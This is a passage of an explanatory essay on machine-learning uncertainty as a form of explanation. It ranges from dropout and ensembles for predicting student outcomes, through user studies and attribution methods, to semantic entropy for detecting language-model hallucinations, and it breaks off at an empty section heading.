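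A specific choice is easier to explain than everything a model does. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for the choice between a singular and a plural verb, whereas the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 per token to keep its predictions almost intact on text in general. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found small sets of neurons that represented the step from the city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

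## A student-performance network whose uncertainty was offered as its explanation

People can measure the uncertainty of a network's predictions without studying its neurons. Thuy and Benoit (2023) argued in *Explainability Through Uncertainty* that this measurement is itself an explanation. Their test case was a small network that predicts whether students on an online course will earn a certificate.

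### The case for calling uncertainty an explanation

Researchers classify explanation techniques by whether they explain a single prediction (local) or a model's behaviour across a whole dataset (global), and by whether they work for only some kinds of model (model-specific) or for any (model-agnostic). Thuy and Benoit classify uncertainty estimation as local, because every prediction gets its own score, and as model-specific, because the methods for separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty differ between kinds of model.

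They then take six properties that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017 as desirable in an explanation technique, and argue that uncertainty estimation has three of them:

- Trust: people can rely more comfortably on a model's confident predictions if it flags the ones it is unsure about.
- Actionability: people can pass the uncertain cases to an expert.
- Robustness: uncertainty grows as the inputs drift away from the training data, so people can discard the worst predictions and keep accuracy up.

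They leave the remaining three (fairness, privacy and causality) to other techniques. Causality is the most serious omission because asking why a model gave one output and not another is asking for a cause.

Bhatt and colleagues see uncertainty only as a complement to explanations, but one of their arguments helps the stronger claim. An automated system can combine a model's probabilities with the harm from each kind of mistake and choose the action with the lowest expected harm. Suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the probability of cancer is p, reporting "healthy" has an expected harm of 100p and reporting "cancer" has an expected harm of 1 − p. The system should therefore report "cancer" whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%.

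A patient with a 2% probability of cancer might ask why the system raised the alarm when the probability was so low. The probability and the penalties assigned to each kind of error fully explain that decision and show what would have changed it. In this sense, uncertainty explains the step from a probability to an action, but it does not explain why the model produced a probability of 2%.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

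An ordinary network gives the same probabilities every time it runs on the same input. To measure model uncertainty, Thuy and Benoit used two methods that give several predictions for each student.

The first builds on dropout, a training technique in which the software switches off randomly chosen neurons at every step so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Normally all the neurons are active once training is over. In Monte Carlo dropout, the random switching continues:

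1. Researchers train one network with dropout. The student network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, with dropout rates of 40% and 50%.
2. They run it on a student's record with a random selection of neurons switched off. On average, about 38 neurons stay active in the first layer and 32 in the second.
3. They repeat this with new random selections, 128 times in this study, and average the resulting probabilities.
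4. They calculate data and model uncertainty from the spread of the 128 predictions.

The second method, a deep ensemble, uses several complete networks that differ in their starting weights and in random details of their training. Thuy and Benoit trained ten, ran each one once per student and averaged the results. Both methods use the same approximation:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, θₜ)

Here x is the student's record, y is the outcome, and θₜ stands for the parameters of one version of the network. T is 128 for dropout and 10 for the ensemble.

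The versions tend to make similar predictions on records that resemble the training data, because training moved them all towards the same answers there. Their predictions can diverge on unusual records, where training did not have this effect. Ensembles usually take more computation, since each member must be trained separately.

### Three courses and three degrees of shift

Colleges want to identify struggling students while there is still time to help. Many earlier studies trained and tested their models on the same course in the same year. A college cannot do this in practice because it learns who passed only after the final exam. It has to train the model on an earlier edition of the course or on a different course, and the new students may behave differently. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

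Thuy and Benoit trained their networks on 2,000 student records from MIT's online introduction to computer science and programming in autumn 2012. The inputs were demographic details and measures of what students had clicked on. They tested the networks on other students from the same course, on the spring 2013 edition, and on a Harvard course from spring 2013 called "The Ancient Greek Hero". The last column below gives the accuracy of predicting the more common outcome for every student.

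| Test set | Standard network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same course, same year (no shift) | 88.2% | 87.8% | 88.5% | 56% |
| Same course, next edition (small shift) | 63.9% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 54% |
| Greek Hero course (large shift) | 27.9% | 45.1% | 31.0% | 72% |

On the Greek Hero course, the standard network's accuracy equalled the share of students with the less common outcome and did not vary over ten runs, so the network was evidently predicting that outcome for everyone. The other two methods did somewhat better, but still far worse than always predicting the more common outcome.

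The methods differed in their uncertainty. The standard network became more confident as the shift grew, and its uncertainty was zero for many Greek Hero students. With dropout and the ensemble, model uncertainty rose steeply, and total uncertainty rose with it.

Data uncertainty, a network's own estimate of how noisy the outcomes are, was less reliable. In both methods it fell substantially on the Greek Hero course, where the predictions were worst. The individual versions of the network each estimated little noise there, and only the disagreement between them indicated a problem. Such noise estimates can be badly wrong far from the training data.

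### What rejection gained

Thuy and Benoit put the scores to use through classification with rejection, in which an expert takes over the most uncertain cases. How many cases to hand over depends on how much time the expert has and how costly mistakes are. One way to judge the result is the accuracy of the predictions that remain. Another, called classification quality, counts a decision as correct if the system keeps a right prediction or hands over a wrong one:

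classification quality = (right and kept + wrong and handed over) / all predictions

Without a shift, the three methods performed about equally. Thuy and Benoit suggest handing at most 20% of cases to an expert, because beyond that the expert mostly checks predictions that were already right. Under the small shift, the standard network had to hand over half its cases to reach its best classification quality, while dropout and the ensemble reached theirs without handing over any. Their advantage came from averaging many predictions, which raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, not from acting on uncertainty scores.

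The uncertainty scores mattered most on the Greek Hero course. Rejecting uncertain cases did not improve the standard network's accuracy, because so many students were tied at zero uncertainty that the choice between them was random. To reach 95% accuracy on the cases it kept, the ensemble had to hand 95% of all cases to an expert. The network with dropout had to hand over 80%. Out of 1,000 students, the ensemble would handle 50 and get about 48 right, and an expert would assess the other 950.

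The ensemble's classification quality peaked at 0.80, when it passed 80% of cases to the expert. Given its overall accuracy of 31%, about 155 of the 200 predictions it kept were correct, and it passed roughly as many correct predictions to the expert. This is much better than chance, but a college that saw these scores would probably decide not to use the network on this course at all. The college would not have got this valuable warning from the standard network.

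Two limitations affect how far the results apply to a real college. Thuy and Benoit note that they met only one of the two requirements for early warnings. The outcomes used for training would be available in time, but the inputs might not be. The study also involved no teachers, so the claim about trust rests on an argument about how people ought to react.

### Why was this student flagged?

Suppose the ensemble gives two students each an 80% chance of missing the certificate, and its ten members agree. One student stopped opening the course material in week three. The other has opened everything but skips the exercises. Both predictions have an entropy of 0.72 bits and no model uncertainty, but the first student may need a phone call and the second a tutor. A teacher who has only the scores cannot distinguish the two students or advise either on what to change.

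High model uncertainty is more informative, because a teacher can infer that the training data probably contained few similar students. This helps explain why the networks disagree. But, as with entropy, the score does not depend on which outcome the networks favour.

Monte Carlo dropout comes closer to an internal explanation than it may seem, because it switches neurons off, as researchers do in ablation. But the software chooses the neurons at random, and the calculation keeps only the spread of the predictions. It doesn't record which neurons were off for each prediction, so it loses the information that might connect the output to particular parts of the network.

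### Using uncertainty to choose an explanation

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, criticise Thuy and Benoit for leaving other explanation methods aside. They propose using uncertainty to decide which explanation a person should get, if any:

- If model uncertainty is high, withhold the usual explanations.
- If model uncertainty is low and data uncertainty is high, give a counterfactual, which is a similar case with a different outcome.
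- If both are low, list the features that mattered most.

The feature lists use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model gives an average student a 40% risk of failing. Knowing only how many videos a student watched raises the predicted risk to 60%, knowing only the exercises raises it to 50%, and knowing both raises it to 90%. The videos add 20 points if they come first and 40 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, 30 points. The exercises add 10 or 30, which averages to 20. The two values add up to the whole rise from 40% to 90%.

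The reasoning behind the rule is that high data uncertainty usually means students with different outcomes have similar records. A counterfactual should then be close by, whereas a tiny change in the input may alter a feature list. Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten datasets with three ways of measuring uncertainty. With a measure based on each case's nearest neighbours, the correlation between data uncertainty and the distance to the counterfactual ranged from −0.45 to −0.89. With an entropy measure like Thuy and Benoit's, the correlation was weaker, and on two datasets it was positive instead of negative.

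The stronger result follows partly from the definitions. Zhu and colleagues defined the counterfactual as the nearest training example with a different label, and a measure based on neighbours is high when nearby examples have different labels. The evidence on feature lists is less circular. The lists were generally less stable where data uncertainty was higher, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.56 for the entropy measure.

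Zhu and colleagues also treat high model uncertainty as an explanation in itself, worded as "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training". But a model that lacks training could make either prediction. Their rule for withholding explanations is more convincing. In their image classifier, the handwritten digit with the highest model uncertainty had a counterfactual that made no sense, and a person is better off not seeing it. They did not test whether people find the selected explanations more useful.

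### What people do with scores and explanations

A warning helps only if people act on it sensibly. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made a prediction, then chose whether to keep it or switch to the model's. Participants who saw the model's confidence scores switched more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others switched at about the same rate regardless of its confidence.

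This did not make their final answers more accurate. The model was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%, and both found the same cases hard, so when the model was unsure, the participants could not give better answers. Rejection has the same weakness, because an expert improves the result only by knowing something the model does not.

In a second experiment, nine people saw Shapley values instead of confidence scores. Their switching did not follow the model's confidence, and their accuracy did not improve. They could have worked out the confidence by adding up the bars on the chart, since a total near zero means low confidence. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead checked whether the top feature looked sensible. Marital status was often at the top, and it looked just as sensible when confidence was low. With only nine participants, the experiment could have missed a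 moderate benefit.

A larger study supports the finding about feature explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, and compared eight versions of Shapley values with giving no explanation. None of the versions reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident in their decisions. Explanations that raise confidence without improving accuracy could make errors harder to catch.

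Written explanations can do better, depending on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave the 20 people in each condition ten problems each, along with an AI's answers, six of them right and four wrong.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
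| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, the differences between the kinds of support were not statistically significant. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so participants saw different mistakes. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, written explanations were clearly better than probabilities, probably because a reader can check a written argument against the question. But such an explanation is an argument for the answer, and it can help people even if it does not describe how the model reached it.

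Two other studies had similar results. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined question answering and found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer, while explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people a fact-checking system's verdict with a certainty score alone, with an explanation of the verdict, or with an explanation of the uncertainty. All three groups relied on the system to about the same extent. Participants could also open the documents behind each verdict, and said they used these in 68% of decisions, compared with 31% for the certainty score.

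Small studies with medical staff give some idea of what happens in practice. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts saw uncertainty scores and still agreed with wrong classifications of blood cells in 12 of 30 responses. Half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty, so the experts had no warning about those. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), displaying uncertainty made 16 healthcare professionals less confident in their decisions, which is an improvement only if they had been overconfident.

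The evidence for explanations is more favourable in medical imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found 34 studies that measured effects on clinical decisions, and 23 of them reported better diagnostic performance. Some of this improvement may be due to the AI's answers rather than the explanations. In one of the review's examples, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations. Cohen and colleagues separated the two effects on the visual puzzles and found that the answer alone accounted for the improvement.

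Some people may also misread the scores. Bhatt and colleagues cite a survey in Germany and the United States in which 20% of participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black boxes for important decisions. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argued that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. Simple models often do about as well when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or number of previous offences. Rudin's main example was a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted reoffending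 about as accurately as COMPAS.

This argument is strongest in cases like the student network, because its inputs are facts a teacher could understand. Thuy and Benoit compared only neural networks, so their results don't show whether a few rules about videos and exercises would have done as well. Such rules would let a teacher see exactly why the system had flagged a student.

Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which transparency, including the use of directly interpretable models, had little effect on whether people trusted a system. Some also suggested that too much information about a model can make people's decisions worse. These findings are a weak reply to Rudin, who wanted people to be able to check and challenge a decision, which does not require trusting the model more.

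A better reply is that interpretable rules include no warning about distribution shift. Rules learned from programming students might fail just as badly on the Greek Hero course. A teacher might notice that they made no sense there, but a measure of model uncertainty could flag the problem automatically. Researchers can also combine the two approaches by training an ensemble of simple models and measuring how much their predictions differ.

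Rudin's argument is also harder to apply to language models. Their inputs are tokens rather than a few meaningful facts, and nobody has a short list of rules that can write an essay or answer questions about any subject.

### Would a score satisfy the EU Court of Justice?

People in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation of some decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman to whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing about 10 euros a month. The operator refused her because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet (case C-203/22). EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court held that this right requires the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied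 to the person's data to reach the result.

The court added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company therefore could not comply by publishing a network's parameters. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

An uncertainty score alone would almost certainly fall short of what the court described. "The model was 80% sure, and its ten versions agreed" does not mention any of the person's data, and gives them nothing to correct or dispute. A counterfactual comes much closer. Under the rule proposed by Zhu and colleagues, however, people would get a counterfactual only when data uncertainty is high, and would not get the usual explanations when model uncertainty is high. The legal right does not depend on how sure the model is, so a company that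 followed the rule would need to explain those cases another way or leave the decision to a person.

The right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It would probably apply if a college used the student network to refuse students a place without anyone reviewing the refusals, but probably not if the college used it only to suggest whom a tutor might call.

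## Tracing an uncertainty score back to the input

Thuy and Benoit offered uncertainty as an explanation, but several other methods are meant to explain the uncertainty itself by tracing it to the part of the input that causes it. A doctor could then decide whether to repeat a patient's scan or their blood test.

### CLUE and the nearest confident input

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), one of the first methods for tracing an uncertainty score back to the input. CLUE finds the smallest change that would make the model confident and still leave the input resembling real data.

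The condition matters because meaningless changes can also lower a network's uncertainty. When the researchers changed a handwritten digit's pixels in the direction that reduced the entropy fastest, they got a noisy image that the network classified confidently. Such an image does not show what was wrong with the original.

CLUE avoids this with a variational autoencoder, a generative model with two parts. An encoder compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder turns a code back into an input. Because the decoder has learned from real data, it tends to produce realistic inputs. The search has four steps:

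1. The encoder turns the original input, x₀, into a code, z.
2. The decoder turns z into a candidate input, x(z), and the network computes its uncertainty about that candidate, H(x(z)).
3. The software adjusts z to reduce the loss L(z) = H(x(z)) + λ‖x(z) − x₀‖₁, where the last term adds up the absolute changes in all the features.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 35 times and then displays the difference between the final candidate and the original.

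The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalises changes to the input. Suppose the original has an entropy of 0.9 bits, a nearby candidate has 0.2 bits at a distance of 0.5, and a distant candidate has 0.1 bits at a distance of 1.2. With λ = 1, their losses are 0.9, 0.7 and 1.3, so the nearby candidate is best. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.9, 0.25 and 0.22, so the distant candidate is best.

CLUE redrew the lower part of one uncertain digit and produced a plausible digit, which suggests that the lower part had caused the uncertainty. For data in tables, it highlights every category that changed and every number that moved by at least 15 percentile points.

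The loss does not depend on which answer the network gave. An ambiguous digit could turn into a clear 4 or a clear 9, and either would count as a success. A person would learn which strokes made the digit ambiguous, but not why the network had given 4 a higher probability than 9. The full formula has an optional term that keeps the new prediction close to the old one, but Antorán and colleagues set it to zero in their main experiments.

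### What people learned from CLUE

To test whether the explanations help, Antorán and colleagues showed machine learning graduate students one input a network was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about. The students then predicted whether the network would be certain about a third. In one question, which used data on reoffending, the uncertain example was a white man under 25 with one prior conviction who had reoffended before. The certain example was an African-American man in the same age group with no prior convictions who had not reoffended. The third was a Hispanic man with the same record as the certain example.

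Ten students answered 18 questions for each way of choosing the example the model was certain about. They were right 82.2% of the time when CLUE generated the example, 62.2% when a person picked it, 61.7% when it was chosen at random, and 52.8% when it came from a single step in the direction that reduced uncertainty fastest.

This is a large improvement, and the students had to apply what they had learned to a new case, which is harder than rating an explanation as helpful. But they predicted only the network's confidence, not its answer. The two examples in the reoffending question also differ in race, previous reoffending and prior convictions, so nobody can tell from that pair alone which difference mattered. Running CLUE from several starting codes gives several possible changes. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller,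 2021) develops this into a method that returns a varied set of explanations, and adds a version that summarises them across many inputs.

CLUE's output also depends on the autoencoder. A small autoencoder cannot reproduce unusual details, so encoding and decoding alone can make a digit with an uncertain classification look more ordinary and lower the entropy of the network's prediction. The displayed difference then includes details that the autoencoder lost but that did not contribute to the uncertainty. Larger autoencoders reduced this problem.

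Even a realistic change to the input might exploit a quirk of the network without removing any real ambiguity. To check for this, the researchers generated artificial data from another model, which let them calculate the true uncertainty. They scored three methods on how much uncertainty or error each removed relative to the size of the change. CLUE did best on images of digits, which have 784 pixels, but a method that replaces selected features did better on law school data, which has only four features.

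### Why variance depends on pairs of inputs

Another approach gives each input feature a share of the uncertainty, as Shapley values do for a prediction. This is awkward when the uncertainty is the variance of an ensemble's predictions, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, worked out why. The variance of M models with outputs yₘ and average output ȳ is

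s² = (1/M) Σₘ (yₘ − ȳ)²

The square multiplies the models' outputs together, and so produces terms that contain two features at once.

Suppose two linear models estimate how far a house's price is above or below average. Each multiplies the house's size and age by its own weights and adds the results. For a house whose size and age are both 1 on some scale, two different pairs of models give:

| Weights for size and age | Predictions | Variance | Size alone | Age alone | Interaction |
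|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 2 and −2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The disagreement about the effect of size is the same in both pairs of models, and so is the disagreement about the effect of age. With weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two disagreements reinforce each other, and their interaction accounts for half of the variance. With weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), they cancel out, and both models predict an average price.

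Removing one feature at a time gives confusing results. In the top row, setting either feature to zero lowers the variance from 4 to 1. Each feature therefore seems responsible for 3 units, which makes 6 in total, though the variance is only 4. In the bottom row, setting either feature to zero raises the variance from 0 to 1. Shapley values add up to the variance in both rows, with 2 for each feature in the top row and 0 for each in the bottom row, but the zeros don't show that the models disagree about both features.

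Bley and colleagues instead compute an ordinary attribution for each model in the ensemble and then take the covariance of these attributions across the models. This gives a table with one entry for each pair of features, where each diagonal entry belongs to a single feature. If each model's attributions add up to its prediction, the entries in the table add up to the variance of the models' predictions.

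The diagonal is the variance of each feature's attribution across the ensemble, much like the spread that Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye use to measure uncertainty about an explanation. The same numbers can therefore measure how uncertain an explanation is and attribute a prediction's uncertainty to its input features. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, note that this holds only for some attribution methods. It fails for those that rely on random sampling, including common ways of estimating Shapley values.

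Interactions between inputs can suggest why a model is uncertain. Bley and colleagues trained ten networks to forecast German electricity prices and examined three days in February 2020 when a storm caused extremely high wind power output. Around midnight, much of the uncertainty came from the combination of high renewable production and low demand. They therefore suspected that the difference between demand and renewable production was driving the uncertainty, and over the whole month the ensemble was less certain when that difference was small. This is a correlation, but the explanation is plausible because fossil fuel plants sometimes sell below cost to avoid the expense of reducing their output.

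A different uncertainty score can avoid the problem of interactions. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* calculates uncertainty from how badly a model reconstructs each feature of a patient's data, so the errors for each feature already explain the score. But a feature can be hard to reconstruct and still have little effect on the prediction. A second version of the score is meant to correct for this by also using each feature's importance to the prediction.

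### Tests with known sources of noise

With real data, nobody knows which features the uncertainty should be attributed to. In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025) therefore created data in which they controlled the noise.

Their method explains data uncertainty and needs only one network, with one output for the predicted value, μ, and another for the variance, σ². Training minimises

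log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²

If a prediction is off by 3, this loss is 9 when the predicted variance σ² is 1 but only 3.2 when σ² is 9. If the prediction is off by 0.5, the loss is 0.25 when σ² is 1 and 2.2 when σ² is 9. The network therefore learns to output a large variance where its errors tend to be large. Researchers can then apply any standard attribution method to the variance output.

In one dataset, 70 features determined the average outcome and five others determined only the amount of noise. Shapley values of the variance output ranked all five noise features at the top, whether Iversen and colleagues averaged over the 200 most uncertain cases, 200 random ones or the 200 least uncertain. CLUE recovered 85% of the noise features in the most uncertain cases but only 5% in random ones. Even in the most uncertain cases, the five noise features received 8% of CLUE's total attribution, compared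 with the 7% they would have received if it had been spread evenly over all 75 features.

The comparison is a little unfair to CLUE, which was originally used only on roughly the 20% of inputs with the highest uncertainty. These rankings are also averages over 200 cases, whereas a patient or student would ask about a single prediction. For single predictions, Shapley values recovered 70% of the noise features on average, and CLUE recovered 7%.

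The researchers also made images containing two handwritten digits. The white digit set the average of the correct answer and the grey digit set its standard deviation, so a white 7 and a grey 2 meant a random number centred on 7 with a standard deviation of 2. A method that passes the variance output back through the network's layers placed 94% of its attribution on the grey digit. Integrated gradients, another standard method, split its attribution for the same network between both digits. A user who saw only one of these heat maps could not tell whether it was accurate.

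### Checking attributions by changing the input

If an attribution is right, changing the features it ranks highest should affect the uncertainty more than changing others. Bley and colleagues replaced features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how quickly the ensemble's variance fell. They scored each test by the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. Across seven datasets, the average score was 0.269 for the diagonal entries of their best method, 0.288 for the ordinary version of the same attribution method and 0.303 for estimated Shapley values.

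When Bley and colleagues divided the interactions equally between the features involved, the score worsened from 0.269 to 0.284. The interactions are part of the variance, but including them made the ranking less accurate. Bley and colleagues suggest that an interaction depends on the current values of both features, so it becomes unreliable once the test has replaced several features.

They also trained five networks to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, leaving every picture of someone wearing glasses out of the training data. On test pictures with glasses, the method attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses. After further training on the missing pictures, the uncertainty attributed to the glasses fell, and accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. An experiment with hats gave a similar result. This is good evidence that the method can identify a gap in the training data,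 although the researchers examined the 100 pictures whose uncertainty had fallen most, which probably made the effect look larger.

To test the attributions of data uncertainty, Iversen and colleagues added random noise to the three features that each method ranked highest, then checked whether the network's variance still correlated with its errors. When Shapley values ranked the features, the correlation fell by 0.16 on the artificial data and by 0.17 on one real dataset. On a small dataset of 1,599 red wines, the correlation barely changed for any method. The results support the attributions on some datasets, but someone with a small dataset cannot assume that they work.

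Schiller and colleagues compared combinations of uncertainty and attribution methods on eight measures of quality, including whether repeated runs give the same explanation and whether an increase in model uncertainty shows up in the attributions. They concluded that no single measure is enough. A low score on the replacement test is therefore only partial evidence that an attribution is sound.

### The same attribution for opposite answers

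Even a perfect attribution of uncertainty would not explain the model's answer. Swapping the two outputs of a cancer classifier reverses its diagnosis but leaves its entropy unchanged for every input, so any method that uses only the entropy will return the same attribution. Attributions based only on an ensemble's variance are also unchanged if every model's output changes sign.

The attribution might show that a blurred region of a scan increased the classifier's uncertainty, and a doctor could respond by ordering a sharper scan. To learn why the classifier rated cancer as more likely, the doctor would need an explanation of the prediction itself. In the artificial data used by Iversen and colleagues, different features determined the average and the noise, so the two explanations shared no features. Neither explanation identifies the neurons involved, because that would require examining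 the network's activations.

### Tracing a reasoning model's success to its training examples

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Attributing their uncertainty to the input takes a lot of computation, because each altered input would require several new samples of long text. In *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhao and Huai (2026) looked for the source of the uncertainty in the training data instead.

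The researchers express uncertainty as a set of responses. The model generates up to 16 responses to a question, and the software keeps those that pass a quality threshold and stops once its confidence estimate is high enough. The researchers set the thresholds on 1,500 other questions so that, with high confidence, the set fails no more often than a chosen rate. A set fails if none of its responses has both the correct answer and acceptable reasoning.

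They then use Shapley values to credit training examples for a set that succeeds. A group of examples S has a value v(S) of 1 if a model trained on that group produces a successful set, and 0 if not. There are too many possible orders to average over all of them, so the software estimates the Shapley value of example u from M random orders:

φ̂ᵤ = (1/M) Σₘ [v(Sₘ ∪ {u}) − v(Sₘ)]

Here Sₘ contains the examples that come before u in order m. The researchers used 256 orders, then repeated the procedure for the reasoning steps inside the most important examples.

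A training example's Shapley value does not show what would happen if that example were removed. Examples A and B each have a value of 0.5 whether the model needs both to succeed or only one of them. Removing A would make the model fail in the first case but would make no difference in the second.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using pictures of geometric objects and arithmetic questions about them. They started with questions on which the model's set had failed. Training on the selected examples made the set succeed in 83% of trials for the smaller model and 100% for the larger one. Training on the selected steps did so in 88% and 75% of trials, respectively. Training on randomly chosen examples or steps never did.

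Those percentages come from at most eight trials each, with a permitted failure rate of 50%. The researchers also approximated the training by adjusting only the models' final layer, because full retraining for every group would have taken too long. They accepted reasoning if its wording overlapped modestly with a reference solution, so reasoning with a serious error could pass.

The experiment intervenes on the training data, not on the question. It identifies examples that can turn a failure into a success, which could help a developer choose what to train on next. The reasoning steps it selects also come from those examples, so it doesn't show a user which step of the model's own reasoning made the model unsure.

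## Semantic entropy and invented answers

When a language model lacks the facts to answer a question, it often writes a fluent, specific and false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. An uncertainty score could help people spot these answers, but the entropy measure used for a classifier can't be applied directly. The student network had only two possible outcomes, whereas a language model can produce an enormous number of sentences, many of which mean the same thing.

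*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), by Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, proposed measuring entropy over meanings instead of over sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the method further and tested it widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024. Semantic entropy has since become a standard point of comparison for other methods.

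### Why token probabilities mislead

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If each has a probability of one third, the entropy over responses is 1.58 bits, although all three give the same answer.

Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token answer only 0.35. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues did too, but they acknowledge that the correction has little theoretical justification, and it doesn't account for differences in wording.

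### How to compute semantic entropy

The calculation has four steps:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times, changing only the random seed. The Nature study used ten answers per question. It also took one answer at a low temperature, a setting that makes the model pick its likeliest tokens almost every time, and judged the model's accuracy by that answer.
2. A language model sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. The comparison takes the question into account, so "Paris" matches "The capital of France is Paris".
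3. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the sums so that they total one.
4. It calculates the entropy of these group probabilities, which is the semantic entropy.

Some companies do not reveal token probabilities, so a discrete version of the method replaces each group's probability with its share of the sampled answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version worked about as well.

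One of their examples is the question of what sotorasib, a cancer drug, targets. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes named G12D instead. Suppose it gives ten differently worded answers, of which six name G12C, three name G12D and one names some other protein. If all ten wordings count as separate outcomes, the entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. With the answers grouped by meaning, it is

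−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits.

The other 2.03 bits came from differences in wording. If all ten answers had named G12D, the semantic entropy would have been zero even though all ten would have been wrong.

The result depends on how finely the software separates meanings. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put the answers into different groups and the method flagged a correct answer as unreliable. The difference would not matter for most purposes, but a historian might care about the day.

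### The results in Nature

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed could have produced a different answer. They excluded errors that a model repeats consistently, such as those learned from a common misconception in its training data.

The researchers tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary maths problems (SVAMP). They withheld any accompanying passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had those passages.

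Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the methods detected wrong answers with these AUROCs:

- Semantic entropy: 0.790.
- P(True), in which the model sees several of its own answers and estimates whether the main one is true: 0.698.
- Entropy over wordings, corrected for length: 0.691.
- A probe trained to predict whether the model's answer is right: 0.687.

Unlike P(True) and the probe, semantic entropy needed no examples of right and wrong answers. Its average score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The test counted every wrong answer, including the consistent errors that the method cannot detect, so it probably understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. But someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the figure for all errors.

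Long texts require extra steps because two biographies of the same person can include different facts without contradicting each other. The researchers split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. However, after the most suspicious 20% of claims were removed, a version of P(True) was slightly more accurate on the rest.

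### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

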